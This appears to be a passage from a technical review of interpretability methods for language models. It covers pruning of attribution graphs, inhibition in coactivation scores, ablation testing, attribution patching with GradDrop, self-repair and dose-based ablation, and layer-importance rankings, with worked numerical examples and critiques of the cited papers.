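These results mainly cover late layers of dense base models, and matching features are much rarer in early layers. For late layers, an analyst should at least compare a transcoder ranking with a ranking of neurons split by sign. If the analysis concerns a particular phrase or concept, the transcoder may separate it better than the neurons do.

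### Attribution graphs and absolute edge weights

An attribution graph shows how features affect one another on one prompt. In *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the nodes are active features, input tokens, output logits and the replacement model's errors. The features come from a cross-layer transcoder, in which each feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

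When the attention weights and normalization divisors are frozen, the edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is $a_s w_{s \to t}$, the source's activation times the virtual weight for that prompt. The edge is positive if $s$ excites $t$ and negative if it inhibits $t$. A graph can have millions of edges, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it before interpreting it.

**The pruning uses absolute edge weights.** The published pseudocode takes the absolute value of every edge and then scales the edges into each node so that they add to 1:

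$$A_{ts} = \frac{|a_s w_{s \to t}|}{\sum_{s'} |a_{s'} w_{s' \to t}|}.$$

It then adds up the strengths of all paths through the graph, $B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \cdots = (I - A)^{-1} - I$. A node's influence is its total path strength to the logits, weighted by their probabilities. By default, pruning keeps the nodes that supply about 80% of this influence, and then the edges that supply about 98% of what remains. The paper elsewhere mentions setting negative edges to zero as an alternative when computing influence.

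The choice affects both inhibition and cancelling paths. Suppose feature S is the only input to X and Y. X adds 3 to a logit, Y subtracts 3, and a separate feature, Z, adds 2, so the logit is 2.

| Feature | Signed effect on the logit, over all paths | Influence with absolute values | Influence with negative edges set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| X | +3 | 0.375 | 0.60 |
| Y | −3 | 0.375 | 0 |
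| Z | +2 | 0.25 | 0.40 |

Using absolute values keeps the inhibitor Y, which the alternative would remove. But it also ranks S first, although removing S would leave the logit at 2, and Z last, although Z supplies the entire net result. S may still be worth studying because X and Y both depend on it, but its influence score doesn't measure its net effect.

Effects can also cancel within a single edge, because each edge sums all the direct and attention paths between two features. If one path contributes +5 and the other −4.9, the edge's weight is 0.1 and pruning will probably remove it. The graph then omits two large effects that happen to cancel on this prompt.

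Taking absolute values affects which edges are kept, but the published graphs still use signs. In the graph for "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", basketball features have positive edges to "basketball" and negative edges to "football". Complete inhibition is harder to see because a switched-off feature is not in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues found that features for known people and facts suppress "can't answer" features, and had to compare prompts to find the suppressed ones.

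Influence still predicts a feature's effect better than activation size does. When Ameisen and colleagues removed each feature on 20 prompts and measured the change in the model's output, influence predicted the change best, followed by the direct edge to the logit and then the feature's activation. Between pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of removal was 0.72. That test used the absolute value of the effect, so it doesn't show whether the graph's predicted direction is correct.

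Later methods still use absolute values for pruning. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces circuits in diffusion models, uses the same normalized absolute matrix. *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild* (2026) also selects edges by absolute relevance but keeps the sign of each selected edge.

### Why coactivation misses inhibition

To study connections across many prompts, Ameisen and colleagues combine virtual weights with data on which features are active together. Their expected residual attribution (ERA) from feature $i$ to feature $j$ is

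$$V^{\text{ERA}}_{ij} = V_{ij}\;\mathbb{E}\big[\mathbf{1}(a_j > 0)\,a_i\big],$$

where $V_{ij}$ is the virtual weight. A second version, TWERA, also gives more weight to tokens where the target is strongly active:

$$V^{\text{TWERA}}_{ij} = V_{ij}\;\frac{\mathbb{E}[a_j a_i]}{\mathbb{E}[a_j]}.$$

Both scores remove large weights between features that are never active together. In an 18-layer model, even many of the largest positive weights connected features that were never active together in about 150 million tokens. For a feature that predicts the names of games, sorting by TWERA gave many more understandable connections than sorting by weight. However, TWERA was also high for many connections with tiny weights, so it does more than remove interference.

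Inhibition is a serious problem for both scores because they can detect an inhibitor that weakens its target, but not one that always keeps it off. Suppose feature $i$ is active at 2 on a tenth of tokens, and a weight of −5 always keeps feature $j$ off when $i$ is active. The two are never active together, so ERA and TWERA are both zero. But a weight of only 0.1 from $i$ to a feature that is always active on those tokens gets an ERA of 0.02.

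Turner and colleagues address this by computing what the target would have done without the weight. If $f_{\text{pre}}$ is the target's pre-activation and $f$ is its activation, the change due to the weight is

$$\Delta f = f - \mathrm{JumpReLU}(f_{\text{pre}} - s w),$$

where JumpReLU returns zero below a learned threshold and leaves larger values unchanged. In the example, the inhibitor contributes 2 × (−5) = −10. If this lowers the pre-activation from 3 to −7, and the threshold is below 3, then $\Delta f = 0 - 3 = -3$. The inhibitor now gets credit for keeping the feature off.

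For an attribution graph, an analyst can check for cancellation by adding up the contributions of all of a node's paths to the chosen logit, once with their signs and once as absolute values. Both sums should use the original edge weights, before the scaling that makes each node's inputs add to 1. In the four-feature example, S has a signed sum of 0 and an absolute sum of 6, while both sums are 2 for Z. A node with a large absolute sum and a small signed sum should stay in the graph, along with the paths that cancel.

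Graphs of neurons need an extra correction because a neuron's activation can be negative. Suppose an input contributes −2 to a neuron, making its activation −2, and the neuron adds 3 to the logit. Multiplying the signs of the two effects would make the input appear to lower the logit, when it raises it. Arora and colleagues instead divide the input's contribution by the neuron's activation, then multiply by the neuron's effect, which gives (−2 / −2) × 3 = +3.

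## Testing a score by removing components

An importance score is useful only if it predicts what happens when a component is removed. Ablation tests this directly, but the result depends on which output the analyst measures, what replaces the component, and which other components are also removed.

### Choosing the output and the replacement

For pruning, the natural output to measure is the average loss on the kind of text the model will process. For a single behaviour, analysts usually measure the log probability of the correct token or the difference between its logit and a wrong token's. *AtP* uses log probability and raises two concerns about the logit difference. The difference is linear in the final logits, which may make gradient estimates look better, and it depends on a wrong token that means little when several continuations are plausible.

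| Replacement | What it removes | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | Everything the component writes | Later layers may receive inputs unlike any they met in training |
| Average over many texts | Only what varies between inputs | The average may be a value that the component never takes |
| Value from another prompt | Only what differs between the two prompts | The result depends on the choice of prompt |

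The score should measure how much the ablation changes a component's output. A neuron that writes (8, 0) on every token has an output norm of 8, and zeroing it may do great damage, but replacing its output with its average changes nothing. An analyst who ablates to the average should therefore rank components by $\|w - \bar w\|$, the distance between a component's output $w$ and its average output $\bar w$.

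When the replacement value comes from another prompt, the swap can go in either direction. Putting the other prompt's value into the normal run tests whether the component is necessary. Denoising, which puts the normal value into a run on the other prompt, tests whether the component is sufficient. If either of two heads can supply the answer alone, replacing one in the normal run changes nothing, but restoring one in the other run brings the answer back.

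### Removing components singly and together

Suppose component X adds 5 to a logit, a later component Y subtracts 4.6, and everything else adds 2. The logit is 2.4. The table gives the logit after each removal, once for a Y whose output doesn't depend on X and once for a Y whose output does.

| Removed | Y always writes −4.6 | Y writes −0.92 times X's write |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.4 | 2.4 |
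| X | −2.6 | 2.0 |
| Y | 7.0 | 7.0 |
| X and Y | 2.0 | 2.0 |

X and Y have the same sizes and signed effects in both columns. Removing X alone lowers the logit by 5.0 in the fixed pair and by 0.4 in the other pair. Removing both lowers it by 0.4 in either case, so an engineer could delete the whole fixed pair with little effect on the logit, even though single removals make it look essential.

The interaction between two components is the joint change minus the sum of the signed single changes. For the fixed pair it is −0.4 − (−5.0 + 4.6) = 0, so the effects add up. For the responsive pair it is −0.4 − (−0.4 + 4.6) = −4.6, which shows that Y's write depends on X. Taking absolute values before adding would hide this difference.

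A full test of a score takes five steps:

1. Fix the output, the replacement and the text, and set aside other text for the final comparison.
2. Remove single components from the whole range of the score, including the bottom, and record each change with its sign.
3. Compute the rank correlation between the score and the absolute change, both overall and within each layer. Depth can affect the score and the damage at once, which makes an overall correlation misleading.
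4. Remove the top-ranked components in groups of increasing size, then do the same from the bottom. Compare each joint change with the sum of the signed single changes.
5. Repeat the group removals with control groups.

One control group should contain random components from the same layers, drawn several times. Another should match the selected components in size. For each component that a signed score selects, this group includes a different one from the same layer with a similar output norm. If removing the matched group does as much damage as removing the selected components, the signed score adds no information beyond size. A size-matched control can't test a ranking by size, so that ranking should be compared with the random group and the bottom-ranked group.

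When there are too many components to remove one at a time, an analyst can remove random subsets. *AtP* puts each component in a subset with probability $p$, then estimates a component's effect as the average effect of removing subsets that include it minus the average for subsets that don't. This estimate is correct if effects are additive, but pairwise interactions shift it by $p$ times the sum of the component's interactions. For X in the responsive pair, with $p = 0.1$, the estimate is −0.4 + 0.1 × (−4.6) = −0.86 instead of −0.4.

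### Attribution patching and the effects it misses

Attribution patching estimates all the single removals from one gradient. If a component outputs $n$ on the normal prompt and $n'$ on a reference prompt, the estimated change in the output measure $\mathcal{L}$ is

$$\hat I = (n' - n)^\top\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial n}.$$

Two forward passes and one backward pass give this estimate for every component. Exact ablation would need 2.7 billion runs to cover the neurons of Chinchilla 70B, a large language model, at every position of a 1,024-token prompt. *AtP* ranks components by the absolute value of the estimate and then ablates the top ones. False negatives are more serious than false positives, because exact ablation exposes a component that was ranked too high but is never run on one ranked near the bottom.

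The softmax in attention can cause false negatives. Suppose a head attends to two tokens whose scores differ by 7, so its weight on the higher-scoring token is 0.999. If patching a key or query reduces the difference to 0, the weight falls to 0.5, a change of −0.5. The gradient at the starting point is so small that the linear estimate of this change is −0.006. *AtP* corrects this by recomputing the softmax exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after it. Doing this for all keys and queries takes less compute than two forward passes.

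The other source of error is cancellation, which can turn a modest error in one term into a large relative error in the total. Suppose a component's direct effect is +5 and its indirect effect is −4.5, so the true total is +0.5. If the gradient estimate of the indirect effect is −4.99, about 11% too large in magnitude, the estimated total is +0.01, which is fifty times too small.

### GradDrop step by step

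GradDrop, the remedy in *AtP*, breaks up the cancellation by blocking one layer at a time:

1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activations.
2. Choose a layer and run the backward pass with the gradient through that layer's output set to zero. This is equivalent to holding the layer's write at its normal value, so the layer can't respond to the patch.
3. Use this gradient to estimate every component's effect, and take the absolute value.
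4. Repeat for all $L$ layers, add the results for each component, and divide by $L - 1$.

The divisor is $L - 1$ because blocking the component's own layer removes its whole effect. With this divisor, a component with a direct effect of 5 and no indirect effect scores 5.

In the example above, let the model have ten layers and let the indirect effect pass through layer 7 alone.

| Blocked layer | Estimated effect |
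|---|---|
| The component's own layer | 0 |
| Layer 7 | 5.00 |
| Each of the other eight layers | 0.01 |

The total is 5.08. Dividing by 9 gives a score of 0.56, compared with 0.01 from ordinary attribution patching. The component now ranks high enough for someone to test it. With 36 layers the score would be only 0.15, because more of the terms would be 0.01.

The score is close to the true 0.5 here only by chance. If the true indirect effect were −4.99, the true total would be 0.01, but GradDrop would still give 0.56. GradDrop's score depends on both the net effect and the amount of cancellation, so it works as a filter but not as a final measurement.

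*AtP* tested the method on Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters. In Pythia 12B, on a prompt about which country a city belongs to, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the most important neurons that plain attribution patching had missed. For three of these neurons, the ratio of direct effect to total effect was 5.35, 12.2 and 0, compared with a median of 0.77 among components that had any direct effect. The first two therefore fit the explanation well. The third had no direct effect, so any cancellation must have been between indirect paths.

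For attention components on the same prompt, most of the improvement came from the softmax correction. GradDrop also helped less when the researchers averaged over many prompts, because the cancellation tends to depend on the prompt. *AtP* therefore recommends both corrections for a single pair of prompts. For many prompts, it recommends the softmax correction alone for attention components and plain attribution patching for neurons. GradDrop requires up to $L$ extra backward passes, or about half that if the code reuses intermediate results.

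To check for remaining false negatives, *AtP* patches random subsets of the components outside the top group. A statistical test then gives an upper bound on the largest effect any of them could have. The evidence covers only how well the methods rank components, so the estimates shouldn't be used to measure effect size.

### Later corrections and the benchmark

Work since 2024 has changed different parts of the estimate. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) changes how the gradient passes through the softmax and normalization layers. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) adds a second-order term to account for curvature, which a linear estimate ignores. *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* (2026) measures the exact effect of ablating a few components, then uses the errors in their gradient estimates to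 correct the estimates for the rest. Its assessment of whether the correction is worthwhile includes the computation needed for the exact measurements.

Several of these methods are tested on the same benchmark, *MIB* (2025), which has a track for finding the circuit, or subnetwork, behind a behaviour. Its baselines include attribution patching for the connections between components, and a version that averages the gradient at several points between the two activations. Arora and colleagues replaced the gradients in the benchmark's two best attribution methods with relevance propagation and left the other settings unchanged. *Matryoshka attribution* learns its ranking, and most of its disagreement with other methods is in the MLP layers.

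*MIB* evaluates circuits of many sizes on two metrics. CPR measures how well the circuit performs the task, and CMD measures how far its behaviour is from the full model's. A circuit that leaves out the heads opposing the right answer may outperform the full model, which improves its CPR but worsens its CMD. Ranking components by signed score therefore suits CPR, while ranking them by absolute score suits CMD, and the interaction-aware method uses absolute scores for CMD. A leaderboard position is hard to interpret without knowing which metric it refers to.

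*Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements* notes that even accurate estimates of each component's effect in isolation don't imply that a circuit will behave like the model when the analyst intervenes on all its parts together.

### Self-repair

Exact ablation can also mislead, because removing a component changes the inputs to later ones. If a head adds 3 to a logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 1, changes in later components have made up the other 2. This is called self-repair, and it makes ablation understate what the head was adding.

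Researchers have repeatedly found self-repair, in which other components partly compensate for an ablated one. In GPT-2 small, "backup name mover" heads take over part of the name mover heads' job when those heads are ablated. McGrath and colleagues found the same effect for whole layers in Chinchilla 7B and called it the Hydra effect. Rushing and Nanda later attributed part of self-repair to the final LayerNorm, whose divisor can shrink when a large write is missing, and part to a few "anti-erasure" neurons, which oppose an earlier head's output and do so less when that head is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

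Repeating the ablation with a frozen divisor removes the LayerNorm part, and the rest comes from components that write something different.

### Ablation as a dose

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has one explanation. They say the apparent backup components were already responding to the ablated component before it was removed, and ablation only makes this visible.

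Researchers studied Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B on prompts that ask whether a statement is true or false. Each true statement has a false partner that differs only in the attribute it asserts. In each model, they identified a "core" of one or two neurons. Replacing the core's activations with those from the partner prompt removed 52.7% to 56.6% of the model's preference for the right verdict.

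Instead of deleting the core, they moved its activation along a line. If the core's activation is $a(x)$ on a prompt and $a(x')$ on its partner, let $m$ be their midpoint and $\Delta = a(x') - a(x)$. At dose $\lambda$, the activation is

$$a(\lambda) = m - \tfrac{\lambda}{2}\Delta.$$

A dose of +1 is the normal value, 0 is the midpoint, which carries no information about the verdict, and −1 is the partner's value. At each dose, the researchers measured how much a later component $r$ supported the right verdict. They did this by replacing its activation with the one from the partner prompt, whose core received the mirror-image dose, and recording how far the verdict's logit margin fell. Their proposed law is a straight line:

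$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda.$$

Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight if the slope $\gamma_r$ is negative, which means the component supports the verdict less when the core's signal is strong. They call it a relay if the slope is positive, which means it passes the core's signal on.

Neuron 7088 in layer 38 of Gemma is a counterweight with a slope of −0.73 and an average intercept of −0.22. The fitted line gives a contribution of −0.94 at the normal dose, −0.22 at the midpoint and +0.51 at the partner's value. The neuron already counts against the verdict at the normal dose, and it does so less when the core's signal is weaker. Deleting that signal therefore raises the neuron's contribution by 0.73, and someone who saw only the rise might mistake the neuron for a backup.

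#### The tests

A component that switched on only when the core failed would give a flat line followed by a jump. Ahmad and colleagues fitted lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1 for 81 later components, mostly neurons, chosen because their output vectors promote or suppress words about truth. The slope was reliably different from zero in 68 of them, of which 52 were counterweights and 16 were relays.

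The researchers then used the lines to predict the results at doses of +0.5 and −0.5, which they had held back from the fit. The predictions explained 65% to 91% of the variance, depending on the model. This is evidence against a sudden switch but only weak evidence for a straight line, because the held-back doses lie between the fitted ones and a quadratic curve through the same three points had about a sixth of the line's squared error. Most responses level off beyond a dose of −1, so the linear law holds only within the normal range of activations.

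The weights also partly predicted the size of the slope. In each model, the size correlated with how closely the core's output vector matched the vectors that the later component reads (rank correlations of 0.55 to 0.82), but this match didn't predict whether the slope was positive or negative.

On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, the researchers used two name movers as the core. Seven of the ten later heads in the published circuit followed the law, and all seven were counterweights. The copy-suppression head had a slope of −0.89, seven times the next largest in magnitude. The five backup name movers among the seven had slopes between −0.02 and −0.13.

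#### What dose an ordinary ablation gives

Any replacement value $v$ corresponds to a dose of $2(m - v)/\Delta$. Suppose the core's activation is 6 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so the midpoint is 4.

| Replacement | Value | Dose on the true statement | Dose on the false statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | −2 | +2 |
| Average over balanced data | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Partner's value | 2 or 6 | −1 | −1 |

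Zeroing this neuron pushes both prompts towards "false" instead of removing the signal, and on the false statement it doubles the signal. Averages can also go wrong when a pair's activations are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. For the two name mover heads in GPT-2 small, replacement with the average gave a typical dose of about 0, but it fell outside the normal range on 8% of prompt pairs for one head and 40% for the other.

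This evidence doesn't fully support the claim of a single explanation. The experiments cover IOI and one other kind of question, measured at one token. They describe how a component's contribution varies with the core, but Ahmad and colleagues leave the mechanism open. They also found that changes in the final normalization divisor explained at most 4.5% of the response in the neurons they checked. This doesn't contradict Rushing and Nanda, because swapping an activation doesn't necessarily reduce the norm of the residual stream, as deleting it can. Ahmad and colleagues keep the frozen-divisor control for deletions.

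Removing a component measures the combined effect of that component and everything that responds to it. Repeating the ablation at half strength, with the component's output set halfway between its normal value and the replacement, is a useful check that takes little extra compute. If the model's output moves by about half as much, the response is roughly proportional. If nearly all the change comes in one half, a single ablation is a poor guide to the effect of smaller changes.

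### Gradient size against ablation

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) compares an unsigned score with ablation in small transformers trained from scratch. Each model had four layers, and each layer had four attention heads and an MLP, for a total of 20 components. The models learned to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, and Ye tested them on lists of eight to eleven.

The score was the norm of the loss gradient with respect to a component's value and output weights, adjusted for the number of weights. It therefore measures sensitivity rather than output size. Ye compared it with the drop in accuracy after replacing the component's output with its average. The rank correlation averaged 0.72 for reversing and 0.27 for sorting, where it ranged from −0.18 to 0.64 across training runs. Replacing the output with zero instead gave similar averages, 0.73 and 0.34.

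Ye calls components "Gradient Bloats" if they rank at least six places higher by gradient than by ablation, and "Hidden Heroes" if they rank at least six places lower. In the sorting models, Bloats clustered in the second layer and Heroes in the last. Gradients were 3.3 times as large in the second layer as in the last, so comparing raw gradients across layers may cause much of the mismatch. Comparing components within each layer would test this.

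| Change in accuracy, in points | Reversing | Sorting |
|---|---|---|
| Two Hidden Heroes removed | −36.4 | −13.9 |
| Two Gradient Bloats removed | −10.1 | −25.4 |

For sorting, removing the components that single ablation had rated unimportant did more damage. In another test, removing Bloats one at a time lowered performance by an average of 3.1 points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8. Ye reports that this is 14 times the damage predicted from the individual removals, and concludes that the Bloats compensate for one another.

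The ratio of 14 is the joint loss divided by the average single loss. The joint loss should instead be compared with the sum of the single losses, which would make the ratio about 7 for two components and 3.5 for four. The pattern also doesn't hold in one run, where the single losses averaged 9 points and the joint loss was 14, less than the sum for even two components. Ye selected the Bloats partly for their low single losses.

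Accuracy can also exaggerate an interaction, because it counts a list as correct only if every number is right. Two removals might each weaken the model's support for the correct answer without changing its output, but change the output when combined, even if neither component compensates for the other. Measuring the loss would distinguish between these explanations. Still, a joint drop of 43.8 points is strong evidence against deleting a group just because each member passed a single-removal test.

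### Transformers and state-space models

*What Does Layer-Importance Reveal About Transformers and State-Space Models?* (Abbes, Islah and colleagues, 2026) compares rankings of whole layers in pretrained models. State-space models such as Mamba carry information along the text in a running state instead of using attention.

The paper measures two kinds of layer importance. A layer's "necessity" is the rise in loss when the model skips that layer. Its "plasticity" is how much its weights change during fine-tuning with LoRA, a method that trains a small add-on to each weight matrix. The table shows how five other scores correlated with these two measures in transformers.

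| Score | Correlation with necessity | Correlation with plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient norm | +0.47 | −0.66 |
| Resnorm, a score based on the residual stream | +0.46 | −0.89 |
| ShapLoRA, a sensitivity score for placing LoRA updates | −0.08 | +0.22 |
| TELL-TALE, a method for choosing layers to delete | −0.32 | +0.65 |
| Activation norm | −0.35 | +0.84 |

In these transformers, layers with larger activation norms tended to rank lower by ablation. This is probably because late layers tend to write longer vectors, while skipping an early layer disturbs every later layer that uses its output. In the Mamba models, all the tested scores correlated positively with both measures, so a score that worked on one architecture may fail on the other.

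Necessity and plasticity disagreed in every transformer with up to 14 billion parameters. Early layers were the most necessary, while late layers changed most in fine-tuning. Excluding the first layer weakened the disagreement but didn't reverse it, and the disagreement nearly vanished in Qwen3 32B and Llama 3.1 70B. The two measures agreed in the four Mamba models and in RWKV, another recurrent design, where the correlation was +0.54. Abbes and colleagues say every Mamba-style model they evaluated showed positive alignment, but they report −0.02 for Falcon-Mamba 7B.

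The hybrid model Zamba2 2.7B allows a comparison within a single network. Blocks with attention make up 16.7% of its layers. They received 36.3% of the fine-tuning change but accounted for only 10.4% of the total necessity.

#### The assumptions behind the theory

Abbes and colleagues also derive the disagreement in transformers from four assumptions:

- No layer amplifies a small change by more than a fixed factor $\beta$.
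- The first layer writes at least $\kappa$ times as much as any later one.
- Most of the low-cost room for fine-tuning lies in the later half of the network.
- The first layer's write has a component along the loss gradient at the output, which they call "generic non-cancellation".

For a model with $L$ layers, these lead to a minimum share of total necessity in the early half:

$$\frac{\kappa}{\kappa + L(1+\beta)^L}.$$

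This guarantees very little for a deep network. With 32 layers, $\kappa = 10$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the minimum is 1.5%. To get a negative rank correlation, one must also assume that necessity falls steadily with depth while plasticity rises. Abbes and colleagues say this is an empirical matter.

The non-cancellation assumption covers only the first layer's direct effect. The proof also requires that later layers' responses not cancel that effect, which the assumption as stated doesn't ensure. The same cancellation between direct and indirect effects causes false negatives in attribution patching, so the theory can't rule it out in a real model, though the measured correlations don't depend on the proof.

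The paper also misreports an earlier result when it says that Sundararajan and colleagues proved that no attribution method can satisfy sensitivity, implementation invariance and completeness at once. Sensitivity here means that if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and give different predictions, that feature receives some credit. Implementation invariance means that two networks computing the same function receive the same attributions.

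The original paper shows instead that integrated gradients satisfies all three axioms. Its attributions are complete, which implies sensitivity. They also depend only on the function's gradients, which are the same for any two networks that compute that function. Averaging gradients along other paths from the baseline to the input satisfies the axioms too. The axioms therefore don't explain why rankings of layers disagree. Ablation, gradients and fine-tuning measure different things, so their rankings could disagree even if each measurement were exact.
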